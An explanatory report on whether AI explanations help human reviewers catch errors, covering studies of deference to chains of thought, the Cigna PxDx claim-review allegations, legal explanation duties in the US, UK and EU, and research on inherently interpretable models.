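### Does visible reasoning make people defer?

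Some products show the LLM's chain of thought, or a summary of it, above the answer. Lack and colleagues argue that this text makes a system look like something that thinks, and that people defer to it when they also believe it knows more than they do. In an earlier study they describe, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. Their paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment, and they accept that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference.

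Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays.

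| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full chain of thought judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw the answer alone. They accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. This result is more favorable to chains of thought than the study's conclusion that they persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People who saw arguments for and against the answer also judged 60.4% correctly, but partly because they rejected more wrong answers, which is what an employer wants from a reviewer. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so most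 of these differences could be chance.

The same experiment suggests that people's sense of whether an explanation helped them is a poor guide to whether they judged the answer correctly. When participants said that a chain of thought had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

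People may also judge reasoning by its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, put omissions, contradictions and invented details into chains of thought about moral dilemmas and showed them to 800 people. Participants often trusted the reasoning if they agreed with the outcome, even when the reasoning was flawed, and a confident tone made them scrutinise it less. A recruiter who already doubts an applicant may likewise trust a flawed explanation for ranking her low.

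A staff reviewer could ask the LLM for the best case for and against each applicant on his shortlist. Even if the evidence for this format is thin, he would have a reason to recheck an applicant's CV if the LLM argued that her eight years in payroll outweigh a gap in it.

### Five hours for four errors

Suppose a claims reviewer checks 200 AI outputs a day and spends 90 seconds on each, which takes five hours. If 2% of the outputs are wrong, she can find at most four errors, or one for every 75 minutes of checking.

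She will probably not find all four errors. If she catches 40% of them, roughly the rate at which people overrode wrong advice on used cars, she finds 1.6 a day and spends more than three hours on each. She may also overturn some of the 196 right outputs, and if she overturns 1% of them, she introduces about two errors and cancels the benefit. The five hours may still be worth spending if each error she catches is a refusal to pay for cancer treatment and each one she introduces is a small overpayment.

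A reviewer with 90 seconds per claim needs about 40 of them to read a 150-word explanation, which leaves 50 for the claim itself. The explanation saves time only if it quickly leads her to something she can check, such as the page of the file that contains the doctor's referral.

With the same five hours, she could instead spend 15 minutes on each of 20 outputs. If someone picks the 20 at random, they will contain 0.4 errors on average, so she will usually find none. If software picks the 20 most likely to be wrong, and they contain two of the day's four errors, she has to catch more than 80% of the errors in that group to beat her earlier total of 1.6. The result depends on how well the software selects cases, and the other 180 outputs go out unchecked.

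### Cigna's claim reviews

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, rejected claims without opening patients' files. One former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit." The article drew on internal documents and interviews with former executives.

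The doctors used software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023. According to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, they allege that Cigna used an algorithm to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". It had earlier argued that the plaintiffs gave no facts to show an unlawful scheme. In March 2025, the court dismissed one legal claim for all six plaintiffs and two others for three of them. By August 2026, *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026) named only two plaintiffs, and both sides were asking for more time. They had not finished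 taking evidence or arguing over whether the case could proceed as a class action, so the allegations remain unproven.

Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm makes little difference to the quality of the review. If a doctor clicks "submit" without opening the file, even a perfectly faithful explanation of why the software flagged the claim can't help him notice that the flag was wrong.

### What a reviewer needs besides an explanation

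An employer can estimate how much time a review needs by timing experienced staff as they decide a sample of cases without AI. If they take ten minutes per claim and the reviewer gets 90 seconds, she can't be making the same assessment. She needs fewer cases, and a better explanation won't make up for the missing time.

A reviewer also needs information that the AI lacked. In the nurse-scheduling study, one participant wanted a person to look over the plan because "several colleagues have a lot of wishes" about their shifts, which the prototype did not take into account. A team leader may know that an employee closed few support tickets in spring because she was training two new colleagues. The recruiter can phone the applicant and ask about the gap.

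Knowing that an output is wrong doesn't help if the reviewer can't change it. The ward managers could decline each suggestion separately, but a claims reviewer may have to write a justification and ask a supervisor before she can overrule the software, while accepting its output takes one click. If she also has a daily target, she has good reason to accept. The employer can check its records for signs of this problem. If she reviews 200 outputs a day and 2% are wrong, she will see about 80 wrong outputs in 20 working days. If she has overruled none, she probably lacks the time or the freedom to do so.

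Without feedback, reviewers can't learn which outputs to doubt. Mishra and colleagues never told participants whether their decisions were right, and many workplaces don't either. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that the complaint against Cigna alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denied claim. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals. If 20 of those denials were wrong, reviewers would not learn of at least 18 of the errors through appeals.

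Employers can create some of the missing feedback. An insurer can have a second doctor decide a random sample of denied claims without seeing the first decision. It can also add a few outputs it knows are wrong and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, much as Wilson and colleagues used their unqualified candidate to check attention. The recruiter could interview five random applicants whom the LLM ranked too low for an interview. If one of them is the strongest candidate, he will have found an error that he couldn't have detected by reading the LLM's 180 paragraphs.

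## What explanations does the law require, and can they be given?

If the recruiter rejects the applicant in 34th place, she may ask why. The doctor may ask the sepsis model's vendor which patients' data the model was trained on. Laws entitle some people to an answer, but seldom to an account of the model's calculation. Most rules require an explanation of how a developer built and tested a system, or how an organization reached a decision. Someone can write that explanation for any model, however opaque.

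A rule is harder to meet if it requires an explanation of what produced a particular output. For a points score, the sum itself is that explanation. But a heat map for an X-ray network may mark the wrong place, and an LLM's stated reasons may leave out whatever determined its answer.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In December 2016, Congress took some software for health professionals out of the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, so software that qualifies is exempt from the device rules. To qualify, a developer must, among other conditions, explain the software's advice well enough for users to check it. A developer who can't or won't do this can still sell the software by meeting the device rules.

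FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency reads the law's four conditions. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information such as diagnoses, test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. The last condition, which the agency calls Criterion 4, is that the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she relies on her own judgment.

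The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet Criterion 4 in other ways, but the FDA recommends that the software or its documentation provide:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the input data, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need;
- a plain description of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
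- relevant information about the patient at hand, including anything missing or unexpected in the data.

A developer can supply the first three items without knowing how the model arrived at any one output. "Machine learning" is an acceptable summary of the general approach if that level of detail suits the user. The data and study results are meant to help the doctor judge whether the software is likely to work for her patients, which is what the Dutch clinicians in the interview study most wanted to know. The FDA expects this information whether or not the software is complex or proprietary, and advises developers to put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader.

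In one of the agency's examples, software compares a kidney patient's diagnosis, test results and demographics with practice guidelines and lists treatment options. It passes if it names the guidelines, shows how this patient's data match their criteria, and identifies any expected data missing from the record. The doctor can then repeat the comparison herself.

In another example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram, based on her record and the radiologist's report. The developer has stated the purpose, the users, the patient population and a summary of performance. But the doctor can't tell which parts of the record the algorithm uses, how the training cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation. The FDA concludes from these gaps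 together that the software is a device.

The "key variables" are the closest thing in the guidance to a request for the model's workings. For a points score, a developer can list them exactly. For a more complex model, a developer would probably show importance scores, which can look complete and still mislead. The guidance contains no test of whether the displayed variables are the ones that determined the output, so a plausible chart that misrepresents the model might satisfy it.

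An LLM can come close to meeting Criterion 4 if it works from sources that the doctor can read. In the FDA's example, software that lists depression treatments fails the criterion because it doesn't provide full reports of the underlying studies or identify the studies that best match the patient. A tool that retrieves guidelines and studies could do both. Describing the training data would be harder. The developer of a product built on a general-purpose LLM can describe the patients in its own validation study, but may have no way of knowing which patients, if any, appeared in the LLM's training text.

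The law's third condition also affects how software presents its advice. The FDA accepts a ranked list of options, but software that gives a single diagnosis or treatment normally fails the condition. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. But in the experiment with radiologists, a ranked list of five diagnoses led to more over-reliance than a short answer did.

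### Urgent decisions and medical images

The FDA does not accept any explanation as satisfying Criterion 4 when a decision is critical and urgent, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. Its examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's data to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm. The doctor's sepsis model is therefore very probably a device, even if its bar chart is a good explanation.

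*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation, explains that the agency used to count urgency against software under both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4, but now considers it only under Criterion 4. For example, software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid the device rules, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

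The guidance doesn't specify how many minutes a professional needs, and the FDA looks at the use the developer intends. If a hospital bought a tool designed for unhurried decisions and then gave its staff 90 seconds per patient, the developer would still have formally met Criterion 4.

Congress excluded image-reading software from the exemption for another reason, the type of data it uses, and the FDA notes that it has regulated such products as devices for many years. A program that marks a suspected lung nodule is a device even if it provides a heat map or a perfect explanation. But a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnosis can avoid the device rules, as long as it doesn't also read the scan.

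The exclusion also covers data other than images. Routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally count as medical information, but a continuous or repeated series of readings counts as a "pattern". The FDA considers software a device if it uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of a patient's deterioration, both because those readings form a pattern and for other reasons, including urgency.

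The recommendations on explanation thus apply only to software whose users have time to read an explanation. Device manufacturers have to meet other requirements, which this guidance does not cover, so a doctor can't assume that her sepsis alert comes with the disclosures listed above.

### The federal label for predictive tools

Until late December 2026, a different federal rule covers many alerts in electronic health records. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the standards for certifying record software. Hospitals rely on this certification to take part in some Medicare programmes.

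Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes" of the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, lists what they include: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The attributes describe the tool as a whole and don't explain why a particular patient scored 40%, so developers can supply them for an image model as well as a points score. A company that builds its product on someone else's LLM may not know enough about the training data to fill in every item.

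ONC has now removed both the AI label and the risk-management duty. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October, and both requirements end on 28 December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), but it still ends the AI label.

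Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some objected that the label's main readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor software, not doctors on a ward.

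Both sides may be right about who read the labels. Clinicians ask for this information in interviews, but a doctor on an evening shift has no time to read 31 attributes about a tool she uses every day. A committee deciding whether to buy the tool needs most of them. From 28 December, a hospital will have to demand these attributes in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends demanding them again with every model update.

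The same commentary recommends that hospitals record how often their own reviewers change an output. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share approved to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI was not necessarily wrong each time, since a reviewer may have had documents that it lacked. But a hospital can learn something from these figures about how the tool performs in use that it could not learn from a list of attributes written before the tool's release.

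### Britain's workshop and the case of OncoFlow

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has explored the question but has not yet made a rule. In March 2025, it held an online workshop with experts from the health service, government, industry and universities. The workshop was part of AI Airlock, a scheme in which the agency works through regulatory problems using real products. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports the discussion and carries a notice that it is not formal policy.

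BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a guide to applying the medical device risk management standard to machine learning, defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand. Where possible, the explanation should include the weight of each factor. If a system is too opaque to be fully explainable, the manufacturer should justify this and provide appropriate mitigations.

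A manufacturer can therefore follow the guide with any kind of model. For the points score, it can print the weights. For the X-ray network, it might argue that no simpler model finds as many early cancers, then limit the network to certain patients, monitor its errors after sale and require a radiologist to read every scan. The same approach would work for an LLM. The radiologist's review is the weak point, because a human check reduces the risk only if reviewers catch the system's errors, and some workshop participants asked how anyone could do this in practice.

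Much of the workshop concerned OncoFlow, a system that supports decisions on cancer treatment. One model extracts facts from the patient's record, and another matches them to treatments, using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. The system combines LLMs with rule-based extraction. Participants considered three ways to explain it:

- a written statement of how the system makes decisions, with versions for different readers;
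- a flowchart of the steps from the patient's data to the recommendation;
- a SHAP chart of the words in a clinical report that most affected what the system extracted.

The written statement describes the system as a whole, so it can be accurate and still not help with a particular patient. Participants wanted the MHRA to provide or endorse a template so that hospitals could compare products.

The flowchart is more useful to an oncologist if the software draws it from a log of what each component did. Suppose the log shows that the first model recorded a tumour as hormone-sensitive and the second then retrieved a passage on hormone treatment. She can check the pathology report and the passage. If the test result in the report is inconclusive, she has found the error without knowing why the LLM misread the report. A flowchart that an LLM writes afterwards may not show what the components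 did, because it is just another set of stated reasons.

A log also can't show information that never entered the system. Participants noted that a model working only from the record may miss patients' social circumstances and preferences, which doctors usually learn by talking with them. They wanted the display to make gaps in the data clear.

They were more doubtful about SHAP, and pointed out that such methods themselves need explaining. Some suggested comparing several methods, since agreement might indicate reliability, but this would be weak evidence because the methods may share the same fault.

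### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives developers duties to the organizations that use their systems, and gives those organizations separate duties to the people affected. The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess.

Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organization to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and where appropriate its performance for particular groups. They must also describe, "where applicable", any features that provide information relevant to explaining the output. A developer whose system has no such features doesn't have to add them, provided the organization can still interpret the output.

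Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. The article refers to the interpretation tools "available", so it doesn't require a particular kind.

For the sepsis model, a developer could meet much of this with a calibration table, a list of inputs and a warning about patients who have just had surgery. The developer of an X-ray network can provide the same kind of information. Helping a recruiter correctly interpret an LLM's rank of 34th is harder. The developer can explain what the rank is for and how the system performed in tests, but if small changes in wording move the applicant ten places, the developer should state that in the instructions too.

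EU lawmakers have postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation if an organization uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. The sepsis patient would have no claim under Article 86 unless his hospital used the model for emergency triage, which Annex III lists separately.

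The right's start date is less clear. The postponement covers the parts of Chapter III that define high-risk systems and set out their requirements. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its start date remained 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, was postponed. An employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too. Until a court settles the point, an applicant can't count on the right before December 2027.

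Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision. If a person really made that decision, this is easier to give than an explanation of how the model works. The recruiter could tell the applicant that software ranked all 180 applications, that he read the top 40 himself, and that he preferred candidates with recent payroll experience. He could say this without knowing how the LLM computed her rank.

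If he read only the top 25, an accurate explanation would be that nobody looked at her application because the software ranked it 34th. That describes the system's role very clearly, but the rank was then the main element of the decision, and "you ranked too low" would hardly count as a meaningful explanation of it. To say more, he would have to find out what lowered her rank, so the lack of any real review creates a duty to explain the model.

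### A phone contract and a credit score

EU data protection law already contains a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice defined it in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy.

The agency told her that it had given certain personal and social data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, the opposite of the result that had lost her the contract. An expert appointed by that court proposed that she receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her verify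 this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must tell her which of her data the agency used and how. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organization must explain its calculation even when it is complex.

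The word "actually" makes this the closest the law comes to requiring a faithful explanation. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency described to CK, the agency has to explain the difference. A plausible account that doesn't match the real calculation is not enough.

The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce for almost any model.

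With a points score, the company can give a complete answer. Suppose it grants contracts at 50 points, and an applicant has 44. It can tell her that she received 10 points for two years at her address, and that five years would have earned her 20 and raised her total to 54. It can also tell her the principle that it adds points for stability and past payments.

An LLM makes this harder. If no person reviews the ranking of the 180 applicants, the law applies. The employer can accurately say that its software sends the CV and the job description to a named model with certain instructions, then invites the 25 highest-ranked applicants to an interview. To find out how the employment gap affected the applicant's rank, the employer can rank her 20 times with the gap and 20 times without it, because one run of each might differ by chance. If her typical rank is 34th with the gap and 31st without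 it, the gap lowered her rank slightly, but she wouldn't have been invited even without the gap.

These tests show only the effects of changes that someone thought to make, so they don't reveal all the principles the model applied. The judgment doesn't specify how many tests would be enough. Image models raise a further problem because their data are pixels. A patient would learn nothing from being told that a different pixel would have changed the result, so the organization would have to remove a recognisable feature from the image without changing the rest.

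The Court was firmer about secrecy. An organization that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access when a business secret was at stake. A vendor therefore can't settle the matter by calling its model proprietary. But an employer that rents an LLM without access to its parameters can't hand them over, so the authority would have to seek them from the vendor.

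This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the earlier SCHUFA case (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an employer probably can't avoid the duty by having someone approve every ranking with a click. If a recruiter really weighs each application personally, the right under data protection law does not apply, but Article 86 is meant to cover many of the decisions that this right leaves out.

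### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who get their work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Unlike the right that CK relied on, the directive covers decisions that an automated system merely supports.

A platform must tell its workers which kinds of decision its systems take or support, the main parameters they use, and the relative importance of those parameters. A worker can ask for a plain-language explanation of a decision about her that a system takes or supports, and can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes her account, or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons. She can also ask for a review, and the platform must give a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.

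The duty to state relative importance is easy to meet with a points score. If an app ranks couriers by adding 60% of a punctuality score to 40% of a customer rating, the platform can publish those weights. For a neural network, it can publish average importance scores, but these depend on the method and baseline, and may not describe any individual courier. An LLM that reads customers' complaints has no fixed weights for "punctuality" and "politeness", so the platform would have to estimate their effects by changing the complaints and rerunning the model.

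Written reasons for closing an account are easier to supply, because the directive requires a person to make that decision. That person can state the facts she relied on, such as six missed deliveries in a week, and the courier can dispute them. But if an LLM flagged the account and drafted the reasons, the contact person can answer questions about them only if she checked the deliveries herself.

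### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover hiring, lending, housing, education and health care, though separate privacy law governs much medical data. Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. If a person asks, the business must explain in plain language the logic the technology used to process their data and produce an output about them, and how the business used that output in the decision. The explanation may include the parameters that generated the output. The business doesn't have to disclose trade secrets.

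These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the regulations, a decision falls outside the duties if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves rankings without opening a CV would not meet these conditions.

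Employers can therefore either use a competent reviewer with time and authority or explain the technology's logic to the people it affects. With a points score, they can easily do either. With an LLM, they can describe the procedure and report what happens when they change the CV, but the regulations don't specify whether that is enough to explain its "logic". An employer that is unsure may find it cheaper to pay for proper review.

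California has a separate law on health insurance claims. Since 2025, insurers there can't let AI alone deny a claim as medically unnecessary. A licensed health professional has to make that decision, considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The law governs who decides and on what evidence, and complying with it doesn't depend on anyone explaining the software's output.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required organizations to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, and how and to what degree the AI system contributed to it. This would have been hard for an organization using an LLM to do faithfully. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After an adverse decision, the new law requires a plain-language account of the decision and the technology's role, as well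 as ways to correct wrong data and ask for human review. An employer can describe the technology's role for any of the three kinds of model.

### The duties compared

The table compares these duties with what an organization can supply. "Yes" means the organization can give the explanation accurately for an individual case, or for the whole system where the rule requires only that.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they explain | Points score | Image model | LLM |
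|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, Criterion 4 | Developer to clinician | Inputs, development, testing and gaps in the patient's data | Yes, unless the decision is urgent | Outside the exemption | Partly: sources yes, training patients often not |
| ONC label, until 28 December 2026 | Developer to users of health records | 31 facts about the tool | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| BS/AAMI 34971 | Manufacturer to users and regulators | Important factors, or a justification and mitigations | Yes | By justification and mitigation | By justification and mitigation |
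| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Developer to organization and its reviewers | Purpose, accuracy, limits and how to interpret outputs | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but a single output may be hard to interpret |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organization to affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes | Medical devices mostly outside | Yes, if a person really decided |
| Data protection law after C-203/22 | Organization to affected person | Procedure and principles actually applied | Yes | Partly, by editing the image and rerunning | Partly, by repeated runs with changed data |
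| Platform Work Directive | Platform to worker | Main parameters, their relative importance, and reasons for decisions | Yes | Partly | Reasons yes, if a person checked them; importance only by estimate |
| California privacy regulations | Business to affected person | The technology's logic and how the business used the output | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Organization to affected person | The decision and the technology's role in it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

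## Should rules ask for readable models or proof of performance instead?

A points score can satisfy nearly all of these duties, but none of the rules requires an organization to use one. Some researchers think the rules should, at least for decisions with serious consequences. Others would have the rules require proof that the system works instead of explanations of single outputs. Defenders of explanation reply that a patient or applicant can't use a system's average performance to challenge a particular decision.

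### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation added to a black box model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation matches the model's output in 90% of cases, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a reviewer can't tell which. This argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, not to narrower statements such as the result of rerunning it.

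Rudin prints a points score for whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. Its five items include one point for two or more prior arrests, one point for an age of 18 to 24, and minus one for an age of 40 or over. The total converts to a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. Software chose the items and points from data. One way to do this is to minimise the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each item. With a penalty of 0.01, an item stays only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

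Anyone who reads such a score can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use, uses more than 130 inputs but leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and it would probably be readable if published.

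A generalised additive model is more flexible than a points score. It replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input and adds up the values:

log(risk / (1 − risk)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Suppose b is −3.0, and the sepsis patient's age adds 0.4, his temperature 0.9 and his blood pressure 1.3. The total is −0.4, which converts to a risk of 40%. If the temperature was mistyped and a normal one adds nothing, the total is −1.3 and the risk is 21%. The doctor can work this out from the curves without rerunning the model. Developers can also edit a curve that looks wrong, as *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* points out.

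### Asthma and pneumonia

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a generalised additive model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Surprisingly, asthma lowered the predicted risk. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of the debate, repeats the usual explanation that hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively in intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied those patients the care that kept them alive.

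A neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because asthmatic patients did well in those records too.

London, a philosopher who favours proof of performance, replies that the model correctly predicted deaths under normal treatment, and that it would be a mistake to use it to choose treatment. He adds that with fuller data on treatments, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That is true only if the records include enough asthmatic patients who didn't get intensive care. Someone also has to realise that the treatment data matter, and in this case the clue came from the readable model.

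But a person had to recognize that the asthma term made no medical sense. A reviewer would have missed a false effect that looked plausible. Some curves are also too irregular to judge. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) raises this problem with standard additive models that include pairs of inputs, and restricts each pair's effect to a simple bump-shaped surface. On six datasets, the simpler models were nearly as accurate as the standard ones.

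### Do readable models lose accuracy?

For tabular data, using a readable model often sacrifices little accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

*Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* (Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for predicting deaths in intensive care. The researchers started from a version of SOFA, a points score for organ failure whose cut-offs experts chose in 1996. Their software used small decision trees to find new cut-offs for each measurement, then assigned whole-number points so that a worse reading never earned fewer. The new score had an AUC of 0.811, compared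 with 0.751 for the old version and 0.818 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to read. However, the researchers excluded 90% of the intensive-care stays because a measurement was missing, and nobody has yet tested the score on other data. XGBoost might also have gained more from the rest of the patient's record.

Other results for tabular data are mixed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably best at sorting cases into two classes, so a developer has to try several. The paper cites earlier work by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between readability and accuracy, though its own comparison included no black boxes. By contrast, *XNNTab* (2025) reports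 that a neural network with features people can label beat fully readable models on nearly all the datasets tested.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worst when many inputs interact. A developer can add a term for each pair of inputs, but 20 inputs form 190 pairs, and a doctor can't check that many graphs.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring readability can never improve the best achievable accuracy, because readable models are a subset of all possible models. This is correct, but the requirement may not lower that accuracy either. In practice, developers don't find the best possible model, and a team that can read its model may get closer to it by spotting mistakes.

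For images, Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains, but thinks developers can build some readability into them. For text, the best evidence so far is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained to pass its calculation through a layer of labelled concepts, chosen from a library of more than 33,000, just before it picks its words. The score for each word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these concepts, contributions from unlabelled concepts, and a remainder. On average benchmark scores, Steerling came within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. The penalty for adding the concepts did not grow as the researchers scaled up.

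Steerling is still small, with 8 billion parameters. The exact sum also covers only the last step, so it doesn't show how the model got from a CV to the concept "employment gap".

### Concepts that leak

Steerling adapts an older design, the concept bottleneck model, which developers often use for images. In such a model, for example, one network estimates concepts from a biopsy image that a pathologist would recognise, such as whether the tumour is high-grade. A simpler model then uses only those concepts to recommend a treatment. If the pathologist disagrees about the grade, she can correct it and see how the recommendation changes.

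The weakness is that other information can leak through the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cancer that has spread, which affects treatment but isn't among the concepts. Suppose the network learns to report a 0.90 probability of high grade for most high-grade tumours, and 0.97 when it also detects signs of spread. Both figures mean "high grade" to the pathologist, but the second model can treat 0.97 as a sign of spread. If she corrects the grade, she also erases the information about spread, and that loss alone may change the recommendation.

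Parisini and colleagues showed the effect with an artificial task in which the right answer was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the values for the first concept resembled the answer to the whole task more than the concept itself.

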